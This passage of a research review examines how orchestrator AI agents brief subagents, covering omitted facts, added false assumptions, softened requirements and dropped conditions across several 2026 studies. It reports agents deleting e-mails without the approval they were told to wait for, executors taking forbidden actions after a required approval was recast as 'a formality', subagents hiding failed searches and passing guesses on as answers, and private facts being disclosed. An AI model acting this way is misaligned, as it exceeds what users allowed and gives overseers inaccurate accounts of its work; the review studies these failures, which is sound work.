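Under strict scoring, one such disagreement fails the whole scenario. This could explain some of GPT-5.5's leaks, which were mostly real information in the wrong brief. But the answer key isn't arbitrary. GPT-5.5 matched it exactly in 69 percent of its written answers, so the roles and instructions usually contain enough to work out what the researchers intended. Reasonable disagreement about roles also can't explain why advice on tag names would go into a bug hunter's brief.

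Scoring written briefs raises a separate problem. A fixed program checks each brief for every fragment's fingerprint, the one-, two- and three-word phrases that distinguish it from the other fragments in the scenario. A required fragment counts as present if the brief contains at least 70 percent of its fingerprint, and an unneeded one counts as leaked if the brief contains at least 30 percent. The program therefore scores a brief with half of a fragment's fingerprint as omitting the fragment when the role needs it, but as leaking it when the role doesn't.

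The program agreed with human labels on 712 of 716 samples, so it is good at detecting whether text from a fragment is present. But Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it can penalize an orchestrator for conveying the same information concisely in new words. It can also miss a leak that the orchestrator has paraphrased. Claude Sonnet 5's coverage fell from 94 percent in assignment to 58 percent in writing, while its precision stayed above 95 percent. The model may have omitted many fragments it had identified as needed, or it may have condensed them too much for the program to recognize.

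Paraphrase can't be the main reason for the low scores, because scores were also low in the assignment format, which involves no writing. The average pass rate was about 19 percent in that format and 16 percent for written briefs.

The researchers also didn't run any subagents, so the benchmark can't show which mistakes would have spoiled the work. It counts every error the same, so an orchestrator fails whether it adds one unnecessary formatting tip or hands over the private tests.

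Other experiments suggest that a little irrelevant text often does no harm. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words in front of test questions. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on each of four tests, but it rose on some questions and fell on others. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, its accuracy fell by 10 points on a broad knowledge test and by 12 on a graduate-level science test. Mistral Large 3's accuracy fell by 53 points on the worst-affected tenth of the science questions. Zhang and colleagues found that this instability tends to grow with the length of the added text, so a distractor paragraph, which is much shorter, may cause less of it. But a subagent may try to follow a misplaced instruction, which it can't do with nonsense words.

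Some direct evidence supports giving subagents selected material. In *AOrchestra* (2026), an orchestrator that chose relevant parts of its history for each subagent did better on 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, than one that passed on only the task or one that passed on its entire history. An entire history is much more than one extra fragment, however, so the result may not apply to small excesses. In *When Context Hurts* (2026), a study of teams of five Claude Sonnet 4 instances, added context improved results on some design tasks and worsened them on others. Giving each subagent only what it needs is therefore a sensible default, though its value varies with the job, and it matters most when a subagent must not see certain information.

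PerspectiveGap also makes part of the orchestrator's job easier than usual. It gives the model all the relevant knowledge in labeled pieces, which an orchestrator usually has to pick out of its own context first. The omissions are therefore harder to excuse than the leaks, since the model had each missing fact on a short list and knew which roles it was writing for. Tests that do run the subagents show that such omissions can matter. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), for example, some software builds failed because the orchestrator had a needed detail and never passed it on.

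## Needed facts left out of the brief

*AppSci-Bench* lets researchers trace one missing detail from the orchestrator's context to the finished product. The benchmark tests how well a language model builds AI systems for businesses. The model, acting as orchestrator, interviews a simulated business user, explores the company's data and delegates the programming to a coding subagent. The researchers then run the finished program on cases the orchestrator never saw.

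One of the seven jobs is compliance review, which needs a program that reads a commercial contract and lists the company rules it breaks. The contract arrives as an attachment with three named fields. The file_data field holds the document in base64, an encoding that turns a file into plain text. The orchestrator's system prompt gives the field names, and a program that looks for the document under any other name won't find it.

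The coding subagent starts each call with a fresh conversation, though files from earlier calls stay in the workspace. Its brief has two free-text fields, "task" and "context". The orchestrator's instructions tell it to describe tasks clearly and include relevant context, but they don't tell it to copy field names exactly.

In one build, Claude Opus 4.8 told the subagent that a request could include "files" and that "the document text is whatever is in the input". The subagent had to guess the field name, and its code looked for "content", "data" and "b64", which were sensible guesses but all wrong. The finished program therefore reviewed contracts without being able to read them, and it scored 0.37 out of 1. In another build of the same job, the brief included the instruction to "base64-decode its file data", and the program scored 0.50.

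A program that reviews a contract without reading it can appear to work because it still returns a report. The same kind of mismatch was easier to notice in a slide-making program that GPT-OSS-120B built. That program expected fields called "filename" and "content" and rejected every request.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

The researchers audited all 292 builds that produced code, from seven models. In the three jobs with attachments, they counted a failure if the code never mentioned file_data. In the three jobs with a required reply format, they counted one if the program's replies broke the format in at least half of the test cases. They then searched the orchestrator's context and its briefs for the missing field names.

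| Cause | Did the orchestrator have the name? | Did it pass the name on? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-off loss | Yes | No |
| Elicitation gap | No, it never got the name from the business user | No |
| Implementation error | Yes | Yes, but the subagent still got it wrong |

The count of hand-off losses is a lower bound. If the orchestrator mentioned a field name only after the subagent had written the code, the audit classified the result as an implementation error, even though the first brief had left the name out. The audit also covers only field names, which are easy to search for. An orchestrator can also leave out a business rule, an answer from the user or a test condition, and a text search would not reliably find those losses.

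The audit could also err in the other direction. It would count a program as a failure if the program read the attachment by trying every field in turn, without mentioning file_data. This probably happened rarely, because the affected compliance builds scored low.

### What the audit found

| Group | Hand-off losses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All builds | 29 of 292 | 9.9% |
| Builds for the three jobs with attachments | 29 of 126 | 23% |
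| Interface failures of any cause | 29 of 54 | 54% |
| Compliance review | 24 of 42 | 57% |
| Slides | 4 of 42 | 10% |
| Customer calls | 1 of 42 | 2% |

The total of 54 interface failures is slightly uncertain because the audit's separate counts add up to 56. Hand-off loss accounts for just over half of either total.

All 29 losses concerned the attachment. Another 25 failures concerned the reply format, and 19 of those were elicitation gaps. The system prompt gave the attachment's field names, but the orchestrator had to get the reply fields from the business user. The best model obtained 65 percent of the requirements in its interviews, compared with 83 percent for people doing the same jobs. When the task description included all the requirements instead, the scores of Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 rose by 7 to 20 points, though nobody tested whether these differences exceed the normal variation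 between builds.

Compliance builds with a hand-off loss scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the other compliance builds. The missing name probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because weaker models lost it more often and would have built worse programs anyway. The two Opus 4.8 builds described above differ by only 0.13, but one pair is weak evidence. In a separate check, only 56 percent of the correct answers for compliance followed from the policy documents, so even a program that read every contract might not score much higher.

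Compliance review accounts for 24 of the 29 losses, apparently because its task specification doesn't describe the interface. The specification for customer calls tells the builder to decode file_data to read the transcript, but for compliance review that name appeared only in the system prompt's general instructions. The orchestrator had the name in both jobs, but seems to have been more likely to pass it on when it appeared with the job's other requirements. The two jobs differ in other ways too, and nobody tested this explanation by moving the sentence from one specification to the other.

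Missing details can also matter outside coding. In *AOrchestra*'s test on general-assistant questions, subagents given only a task instruction failed because they lacked records of earlier steps and the small clues found during them.

### Models that lost nothing

Each model made 18 builds for the jobs with attachments, six per job. Two of the seven never lost the field name.

| Model | Builds with a hand-off loss, out of 18 |
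|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 |

The researchers conclude that strong models mostly avoid this failure and that weaker ones show it only intermittently. They argue that if splitting the work between two agents made the loss unavoidable, it would appear in every build.

The weaker models look much worse on compliance review alone. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the name, so all 24 losses came from the other five models' 30 builds. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 can account for at most four each, so Sonnet, Haiku and GPT-OSS-120B must have lost it in at least 16 of their 18 compliance builds. Their losses look intermittent mainly because the totals include two other jobs in which they rarely lost the name.

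The perfect records also rest on few difficult cases. Opus 5 kept the name in all six compliance builds, which rules out frequent losses but not occasional ones. If it lost the name in half of all such builds, it would have less than a 2 percent chance of keeping it in all six. If it lost the name in one build in ten, that chance would be 53 percent.

Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also did the same jobs in their developers' own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. In 18 builds each, none of them failed to read an attachment. The agent that read the interface specification also wrote the code, so nothing had to pass through a brief. This is good evidence that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could handle the field name and that delegation caused their losses. But these setups also supplied the specification as a file, which may itself have helped.

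Avoiding the hand-off did not always produce better programs. The benchmark's main score uses the worst of three builds for each test case. With instructions to test and improve its own work, Opus 5 scored 59 percent in Claude Code and 45 percent when it had to brief a subagent. Without those instructions, it scored 52 percent in Claude Code and 56 percent with the subagent.

### Will better models solve the problem?

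Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 suggests that newer models can learn to pass on a name that is written in their prompt. But a model's general ability doesn't fully predict whether it will do this. Kimi K3 had a lower overall score than Opus 4.8 but never left the name out. GPT-5.5 had more than four times Opus 4.8's pass rate on PerspectiveGap, but left the name out as often as Opus 4.8 did.

An orchestrator often has to pass on something less clear-cut than a field name, such as a conclusion it drew from several failed attempts. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this in 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one, the agent must set two dials to match the states of two lamps and press buttons in the right order before time runs out. The screen doesn't explain any of this. An agent that doesn't know the rules almost always fails,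 but one that reads a 300-character statement of them almost always succeeds.

Liu compared a single agent that played eight rounds and kept its full history with a chain of eight agents that played one round each. Each agent in the chain left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight rounds, the chain had reached about the level the single agent reached after four. Depending on the model, the chain lost 19 to 48 percent of the benefit of the full history.

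Stronger models also lost information, but in harder worlds. A model lost nothing in worlds it could learn within two rounds or could not learn at all, and it lost the most in worlds between those extremes. If orchestrators behave the same way, a better model will leave out fewer needed facts on today's jobs, but users may then give it harder jobs where it leaves them out again.

Much of this loss happened before the hand-off, because the writer had not yet worked out the rule. Liu showed this by letting each writer read the records of all earlier rounds. The notes were still limited to 300 characters, but on the worlds with the largest losses they recovered 70 to 82 percent of what the ordinary chain had lost. One model, GPT-6.1 Sol, included 47 percent of a world's facts in its notes, up from 24 percent. An orchestrator that relies on summaries of earlier work could likewise leave the cause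 of a bug out of a brief because it never saw all the evidence together.

These notes went to successors who took over the same job, and 300 characters is a much tighter limit than most briefs have. Longer notes reduced the loss. Liu's results are therefore better evidence of how hard it is to pass on unfinished understanding than of how often ordinary briefs omit facts.

### A much lower figure from older systems

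Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, found that agents rarely withheld information. They collected 1,642 records of seven multi-agent systems working on programming, math and general-assistant tasks. Experts studied 150 records to develop MAST, a taxonomy of 14 types of failure, and a language model then applied it to the whole collection. The human annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

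Three of the 14 types involve missing information:

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Share of labeled failures |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to ask for clarification | An agent goes ahead although something it needs is missing or unclear | 6.8% |
| Loss of conversation history | An agent loses track of earlier exchanges | 2.8% |
| Information withholding | An agent has information that another needs and doesn't share it | 0.85% |

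Information withholding includes facts that an orchestrator leaves out of a brief, as well as facts that a subagent doesn't report back. In Cemri and colleagues' main example, an agent in charge of phone tasks doesn't tell its supervisor what format a username needs. The supervisor doesn't ask, and the logins keep failing. Withholding was rare, but it appeared almost only in runs that failed.

The 0.85 percent is a share of all failures, so it is compatible with the 54 percent in *AppSci-Bench*, which is a share of one narrow kind of failure in a system where the subagent saw only its brief. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST came from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. In such a system, an agent may find a fact in the shared material even if no other agent mentions it.

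Withholding is also hard to recognize because, as Liu notes, we usually can't observe what the writer knew on real tasks. *AppSci-Bench* avoided this problem by putting a name in every orchestrator's prompt and then checking for it. A judge given only a vague message and a failed result may blame the agent that received the message.

The models in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* are also old. They came from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, which first appeared in 2023 and 2024. MAST also doesn't cover every type of failure. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) examined failures reported on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that 63 percent were of types missing from MAST, although MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents.

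Withholding appears to be more common when agents start with different facts. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied MAST to three small open models on three sets of tasks, with GPT-5 mini as the judge, and found withholding in 18.5 percent of conversations. This is a share of conversations, not failures, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. After training meant to improve how they share information, the models ignored their teammates less often and asked for needed clarification more often, but withholding barely changed, at 18.7 percent.

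### How small losses add up

A large job can require dozens of briefs, so even a low rate of omission can matter. Suppose each brief has a probability *p* of leaving out a fact that its reader needs, and one omission doesn't affect the chance of another. Each brief is then complete with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* briefs are complete with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one omission is

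1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance of an omission per brief | 5 briefs | 20 briefs | 100 briefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | more than 99.9% |

To keep the risk of omitting a needed fact below 10 percent over 20 briefs, an orchestrator would have to omit one from no more than about 1 brief in 190. The 9.9 percent rate in *AppSci-Bench* is per build, and a build can include several briefs. It can still serve as *p* for whole jobs, and ten jobs would then have about a 65 percent chance of at least one loss.

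*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a mathematical model of teams of agents, expresses each step's risk *p* as −log(1 − *p*). These values can be added across steps, even when the risks differ. With natural logarithms, a 5 percent risk of an omission is about 0.051. The total for 20 briefs with that risk is 1.03, and the chance that none of them has an omission is e⁻¹·⁰³, or 36 percent. In the model, a step's risk depends on how much the agent has to handle, so later briefs in a long job may be riskier than early ones.

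Omissions often have a common cause, which makes a loss less likely overall but affects more builds when it happens. The formula can then be misleading. Suppose a company orders seven builds of one type, equally likely to be any of the benchmark's seven jobs. With the average loss rate, the formula gives a 52 percent chance of at least one hand-off loss. With each job's own rate, the chance is only 24 percent, because four of the jobs had no losses. But if the company orders compliance programs, a loss is almost certain, and about four of the seven builds will have one.

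One error can also lead to others. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* cites an experiment in which accuracy per step fell during a long task, partly because errors already in the context made new ones more likely. When this happens, a formula based on the error rate of the first few briefs underestimates the total risk.

Losses also build up along chains of delegation. If a fact passes through three briefs in a row, each with a 5 percent chance of omitting it, it has a 14 percent chance of not reaching the last subagent. Earlier omissions also affect more subagents, because they carry through the rest of the chain.

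Some omissions do no damage, because the subagent may find the fact itself or a later check may catch the mistake. If only one omission in five does damage, a 5 percent omission rate damages 1 percent of briefed tasks, and the chance of damage in at least one of 20 briefs falls from 64 to 18 percent. In the log-out example, leaving out the test command would be much less likely to do damage than leaving out the ban on interface changes.

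## False assumptions added and requirements weakened

A brief can mention everything the subagent needs and still mislead it. In the log-out case, the orchestrator might guess which bug the user meant and write "Fix the log-out button", turn the ban on interface changes into a preference, or write "The cookie code is not the cause" after testing that code in only one browser. A subagent may find these errors harder to notice than an omission because the brief looks complete.

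### Delegated web searches

In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) tested delegation on questions that require several unrelated facts, such as the release years of five books. These questions are easy to divide, so failures are less likely to come from a bad plan than in most delegated work.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and a small Qwen3 model. When delegating, the orchestrator could not search the web itself. It wrote briefs for subagents running on the same model, and each subagent searched from a fresh context and returned only its final answer.

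Four datasets covered the release years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates when they won, countries' GDP growth and the launch years of award-winning products. Each had older facts, from 2014 to 2021, and recent facts, from 2025 or 2026. The recent facts came after the models' training cutoffs.

| Setup | Who finds the answers | Correct, older facts | Correct, recent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | The model, from memory | 53% | 1% |
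| Single agent | The model, with web search | 77% | 75% |
| Optional delegation | The orchestrator from memory, or a subagent with web search | 74% | 64% |
| Forced delegation | A subagent with web search | 77% | 66% |

Forced delegation matched the single agent on older facts but fell 9 points behind on recent ones. Much of this gap came from GPT-5. On GDP growth in 2025, GPT-5 got 89 percent right as a single agent, 43 percent with optional delegation and 35 percent with forced delegation. The drop from 89 to 35 percent accounts for over a third of the average gap. Together with GPT-5's drop on recent books, from 91 to 60 percent, it accounts for more than half.

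Forced delegation did beat the single agent in 10 of the 32 combinations of model, dataset and period. Six of those ten involved Qwen, which gained 25 points on recent products. Qwen often had the lowest score when it worked alone, so it may have benefited most from handling one item at a time. Claude's score on older products rose from 73 to 89 percent. Some of these comparisons are noisy because the recent sets contain only 20 questions about books and 12 about Nobel laureates.

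### How a novel became a song

*The Night We Met* is a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5's training data ended in September 2024, so it could not have included the book, but it did include a song with the same title. GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of the song "The Night We Met" by Lord Huron. The subagent correctly answered 2015 for the song, so the user got the wrong year for the novel.

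The user's wording was partly responsible. In the example from Stojanovska and colleagues, the user asks for the release year "for each of the following" and then lists titles without saying that they are books. The orchestrator did not tell the subagent about this ambiguity. If the brief had said "I don't know whether this is a book, a film or a song", the subagent might still have returned the better-known song, but it would have had a reason to report other works with that title.

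GPT-5, as orchestrator, asked a subagent for the release year of "the most notable film or short film" titled *The Calamity Club*, which is a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett. The novel appeared three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent guessed 1913, and GPT-5 passed that on as its answer.

A language model then compared each brief with the user's question and picked out the details the orchestrator had added. The table shows how often the added medium, such as "novel" or "film", was correct. For the single agent, the table covers what it added to its first web search.

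| Model | Single agent, older → recent books | Forced delegation, older → recent books |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% → 63% | 93% → 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% → 28% | 58% → 21% |
| Qwen3 | 82% → no figure | 69% → 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% → 0% | 64% → 0% |

Orchestrators also sometimes named an author, and for recent books every author they named was wrong. GPT-5 named authors much less often for recent books than for older ones, which suggests that it partly detected gaps in its own knowledge, though it still added other details.

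Claude's results show that single agents made bad guesses too. But a single agent can see that it added "film" itself and drop the word when the search turns up a novel, while a subagent can't tell whether "film" came from the user or was the orchestrator's guess.

A rule against adding anything would also do harm. When briefing a subagent about the book *Sebring*, the orchestrator correctly added that the author was Kristen Ashley, which helped the subagent find the right book. Orchestrators need to mark in the brief which information came from the user and which is their own belief.

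The orchestrator overestimated what it knew itself, as Ackerman's models did when objects moved while their character was out of the room. This differs from the curse of knowledge, in which a writer overestimates what the reader knows. The orchestrator also misjudged what its reader needed, because a subagent has to know which parts of a brief are guesses.

### Why the subagent may not object

The brief about *The Calamity Club* is based on the false assumption that the user wants a film. A careful subagent could have discovered the error, because its searches kept turning up a novel. The error in the brief about *The Night We Met* was much harder to discover. Lord Huron did record the song, so the brief was wrong only about what the user wanted, and the subagent never saw the user's question.

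Models often accept a false premise even when they could discover that it is false. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into user queries, ranging from neutral questions to demands for an article with evidence for the claim. Models that reason before answering failed to challenge 26 to 42 percent of false claims on average, and 37 to 70 percent when the user demanded such an article.

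They also read 240 responses in which two open models had supported a false claim, and in 57 percent of them the model had expressed doubt in its reasoning. The questions imitate what users ask rather than what orchestrators write, and the models date from 2025. But a brief is also an instruction, so it may resemble the forceful demand more than the neutral question.

*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that methods for rejecting false premises consistently made models worse at answering questions whose premises were true, mainly because the models rejected premises they could not verify. A fresh subagent usually can't verify what the user asked for, so telling it to challenge every premise might lead it to reject true premises in its brief.

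### Errors that never reach the orchestrator

False additions are only one possible cause of the accuracy gap in *Lost in Delegation*. Subagents also failed to report problems. In one case, the orchestrator told a subagent to get GDP figures from the World Bank's website. The site refused access, but the subagent did not report this, and the orchestrator sent more requests that failed in the same way.

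Websites refused 13 percent of attempts to open a page by single agents, 17 percent under forced delegation and 20 percent under optional delegation. On items where this happened, single agents still found the right answer 73 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent under forced delegation and 52 percent under optional delegation. The single agent could see which site had failed and try another. But the items may have differed in difficulty, so the missing error reports in the delegated setups may not explain the whole difference.

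*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) uses "confidence laundering" for a similar loss, in which a polished final answer hides the doubts and weak evidence behind it. *LProp* (2026) describes how later steps may then treat a tentative judgment as a reliable premise. An example is the 1913 date for *The Calamity Club*, which the subagent guessed and the orchestrator adopted.

Stojanovska and colleagues told subagents to report every page they could not open. On recent GDP questions with forced delegation, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 35 to 44 percent, still far below the single agent's 89 percent. GPT-OSS's accuracy fell from 73 to 64 percent. If lost error reports were the main cause, this instruction should have helped more, although the reports help only if the orchestrator uses them well.

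The setups differed in other ways that could have affected accuracy:

- A single agent with five books could make ten searches and spend most of them on a difficult title. Each subagent could make only two. The orchestrator could send another subagent, but that one would start from nothing.
- GPT-5 repeated its previous search in other words more often when it delegated, in 19 percent of consecutive pairs of searches compared with 8 percent when it worked alone.
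- Orchestrators sometimes delegated the same item again after receiving a correct answer, or rejected the answer. One insisted that a novel from 2016 had come out in 2022.
- With optional delegation, orchestrators answered 21 percent of items from memory, sometimes wrongly.

From memory, GPT-5 got only 38 percent of the GDP growth rates for 2019 right, but with forced delegation it got 98 percent. Its subagents could evidently look up GDP figures, so delegation alone doesn't explain the collapse on the 2025 figures. A country and a year are also harder to misidentify than a book title. The GDP collapse was therefore probably caused more by failed searches, and the fall on books more by false assumptions. Nobody reran the questions with corrected briefs, which would show how much each cause contributed.

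### When a requirement becomes a formality

An orchestrator can get a fact right but change what that fact requires of the subagent. Li, Ma and colleagues call this a loss of "operational force" in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026). In their example, a ban on deleting anything outside the folder for login code becomes an instruction to "clean up irrelevant files". The new instruction still concerns deleting files, but it allows the subagent to delete files outside that folder.

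Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested this with invented office tasks. In one, an agent has to send a vendor summary before a deadline, but company policy requires a security review first, and the approval is missing. A reviewer notices this, but the note to the next agent describes the approval as "a formality that will be completed after". That agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

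They describe a requirement of this kind with four fields:

| Field | In the vendor example |
|---|---|
| Stop status | Do not send the summary yet |
| Prerequisite | Approval from the security review |
| Responsible party | Whoever has the authority to approve |
| Fallback | Request approval |

In each trial, a reviewer with access to the full policy identified the requirement, a model wrote a handoff note, and an executor chose an action after reading the note but not the policy. The reviewer was right in all 1,296 main trials, so any loss must have happened afterward.

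Sun, Wang and colleagues varied how the model wrote the note. In the control condition, the requirement went into the note unchanged. In other conditions, the model had to shorten the note over several stages, fit the requirement into an existing plan, or leave the missing approval for someone later in the process.

| What happened to the requirement | It lost its force | The executor chose a forbidden action |
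|---|---|---|
| It stayed unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| The model shortened the note but kept a format for the fields | 28% | 0% |
| The model cited a similar past case | 38% | 24% |
| The model fitted it into an existing plan | 65% | 29% |
| The note came after repeated assurances of low risk | 76% | 33% |
| The model left the approval to someone later in the process | 77% | 61% |
| The model shortened the note over several stages | 97% | 32% |

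The middle column also includes notes that dropped part of the requirement, so it doesn't measure softer wording alone. Shortening notes in several stages damaged the most notes, but assigning the approval to someone else led to almost twice as many forbidden actions. A likely reason is that a shortened note gives the executor less information, while a note that assigns the approval to someone else gives it a reason to proceed.

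To find out which parts of a requirement mattered, the researchers restored the missing fields in 64 damaged notes and gave each note to two executors.

| What they restored | Executor recognized the requirement | Executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four fields | 99.2% | 0% |
| Everything except the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| Everything except one of the other fields | 91–92% | 0% |

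In a related test with newly written notes, restoring only the stop status cut forbidden actions from 81 percent to zero, while restoring only the prerequisite cut them to 73 percent. An executor may thus carry on if it reads "security approval is missing", but it stops if it reads "do not send". In the log-out brief, the orchestrator has to say that the subagent must not change the public interface, not just that other programs use it.

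These results depend heavily on how the executor was told to read the notes. It was instructed to treat the note as authoritative and to stop for an explicit blocker but not for a caveat. An executor that read "a formality" and went ahead was therefore following its instructions. Under a different prompt, which required it to check for authorization, forbidden actions fell from 85.2 to 1.6 percent, even though the notes were just as damaged. A careful subagent can make up for a weak brief, but the next agent to rely on the same note may not be as careful.

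The rates in these tables also don't measure how often orchestrators weaken requirements in ordinary work, because the experiment pushed the models into doing it. Results varied widely between models. Across all the main conditions, including the controls, a DeepSeek V4 Pro executor chose a forbidden action in 58 percent of trials when it could reason first, and GPT-5.4-mini never did.

### Facts that arrive without their conditions

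*Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studies statements that limit how a reader may use a fact. For example, someone might tell a scheduling agent about their appointment with an immigration lawyer and ask it to tell the coordinator only that they are unavailable. Other statements in the study say that a fact is unconfirmed or was shared in confidence.

Models wrote handoff notes from 36 short invented conversations, sometimes with a limit of 25 words. A judge model scored how well each note kept every condition and every fact needed for the job. An item scored 1 if it was preserved, 0.75 if paraphrased, 0.35 if weakened and 0 if absent.

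| Model | Conditions, ordinary notes → 25-word notes | Needed facts, ordinary notes → 25-word notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.95 → 0.69 | 0.99 → 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.88 → 0.58 | 0.98 → 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 → 0.56 | 0.99 → 0.98 |

The notes omitted conditions more often than they weakened them. The 25-word notes omitted between 25 and 39 percent of conditions, depending on the model, and weakened only 1 to 7 percent. The notes almost always included the needed facts.

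Some kinds of condition were much easier to lose than others. In GPT-5-mini's shortest notes, rules about who may hear something scored 0.81, but expressions of uncertainty scored 0.48 and statements that someone had shared a fact privately scored 0.29. An orchestrator trying to keep a brief short might therefore mention "the token renewal code" but leave out the words "I suspect".

The 25-word limit is harsh, and the original conversations averaged only 29 words, so the models had little to condense. But the same pattern appeared in 493 agent records from an existing privacy dataset, where the shortest notes scored 0.28 for conditions and 0.95 for facts. Even open-ended notes scored only 0.47 for conditions. Those records are closer to real agent work, although they are also partly artificial.

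Wang, Goyal and colleagues tested the effect of these losses by giving GPT-5-mini the same private facts with conditions of different strength and counting how often it disclosed the facts.

| Condition in the note | Disclosures out of 48 |
|---|---|
| None | 44 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 |
| A polite request to consider not disclosing the fact | 6 |
| A statement that the fact is confidential | 2 |
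| An order not to disclose it | 2 |

A polite request worked fairly well because it named the action to avoid. "Use discretion" sounds cautious but doesn't specify an action. Softer wording did make the executor go ahead in the vendor example, but that note also gave a reason to proceed, and the executor had instructions to disregard caveats. Softer wording seems to do the most harm when the brief also gives the reader a reason to ignore it.

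When the researchers changed the label on the conditions from "context" to "instructions", the average score for conditions changed by no more than about 0.07 in either direction across two models and two length limits. This result doesn't support the explanation that the loss occurs because models treat conditions as background and facts as the substance.

Disclosures also happen without delegation. When GPT-5-mini worked alone with the whole conversation, including its explicit conditions, it revealed the private fact in 20 of 48 cases. With a handoff note that kept an explicit condition, it did so in only 2. A model with the complete history may not follow the rules in it, and a clear note can work better.

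### What happens when nobody asks for a weaker brief

The summaries that replace older parts of a long conversation are better evidence of what models leave out without being asked to. An orchestrator may have to write its briefs from these summaries, though they are not briefs themselves.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on GPT-OSS-120B to suggest e-mails for deletion and told it not to act until the user approved. In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the software summarized its context. Afterward, it deleted e-mails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted e-mails in 28 of those, compared with 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it.

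In one of the summaries, the task had changed from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional e-mails and spam. This may explain why restating the instruction afterward reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions only from 30 to 13. The agent had the rule again, but it also had a summary that described its job as deleting e-mails.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in real coding sessions, where summaries dropped instructions on how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. They point out that an agent can use its files to recover much of what it has built, but a rule may exist only in the conversation. The ban on changing the public interface is the kind of instruction that gets lost this way.

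### How the three errors differ

| What the orchestrator does | In the log-out brief | Why the subagent may not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Fills a gap from memory | "Fix the log-out button" | The button exists and may even have a flaw |
| Changes the force of a statement | "Try to keep the interface stable" | The brief covers the interface, so nothing seems to be missing |
| Drops a condition | "The cookie code is not the cause", when it tested only one browser | A result from one browser reads like a general result |

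An orchestrator that fills a gap from memory lacks the right information. Thinking more about what the subagent knows would not supply it, though it might lead the orchestrator to label its guess or pass on the user's exact words. If the orchestrator instead softens a requirement or drops a condition, the right information was in its context, so comparing the brief with that context can reveal the error. A keyword search like the one in *AppSci-Bench* would detect some missing conditions, but it would count a softened ban as passed on if the word "interface" still appeared in it.

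A longer brief helps mainly with dropped conditions, since the models kept most of them when they had room. It doesn't reliably prevent weakened requirements, because the orchestrator may use the extra words to call a required approval a formality. An orchestrator that is wrong about what the user wants can also describe the wrong thing in more detail.

A dropped condition can also become a false assumption as work passes down a chain of agents. Suppose the orchestrator writes "I suspect the token renewal code", and the subagent then tells its own helper to "repair the fault in the token renewal code". The subagent has left out "I suspect", so the helper wrongly takes the location of the fault as established. Wang, Goyal and colleagues found that such losses can accumulate. When notes passed through three agents and each could recall only part of the previous note, GPT-5-mini's score for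 conditions fell by 0.38 between the first note and the third. The number of disclosures of private facts didn't rise steadily, because some later notes had lost the fact along with the rule that protected it.

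## Measuring the quality of a brief

Checking only the executors' actions can miss flaws in a brief, because a flawed brief doesn't always lead to bad work. In a study by Sun, Wang and colleagues, ordinary handoff notes never presented a requirement as binding, and executors chose a forbidden action in 54 percent of trials. When models summarized the requirement lightly, a quarter of the notes still failed to present it as binding, yet no executor chose a forbidden action.

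Researchers have five main ways to assess a brief. The table starts with the one that isolates the brief most directly.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main cost | What it can confuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score the text | The brief and a list of needed facts | Facts present, missing and added | Writing the list | A paraphrase with an omission |
| Trace a failure | A failed run and what each agent had in its context | The last agent that held the missing fact | Complete records and hours of reading | A poor brief with a poor plan |
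| Replay with one fact restored | A saved starting state and two versions of the brief | The change in the success rate | Many runs for each fact | The value of a fact with the effect of emphasizing it |
| Compare with full context | The same subagent model, with the brief and with the whole history | The success lost or gained | Processing long histories | Missing facts with the distraction of a long history |
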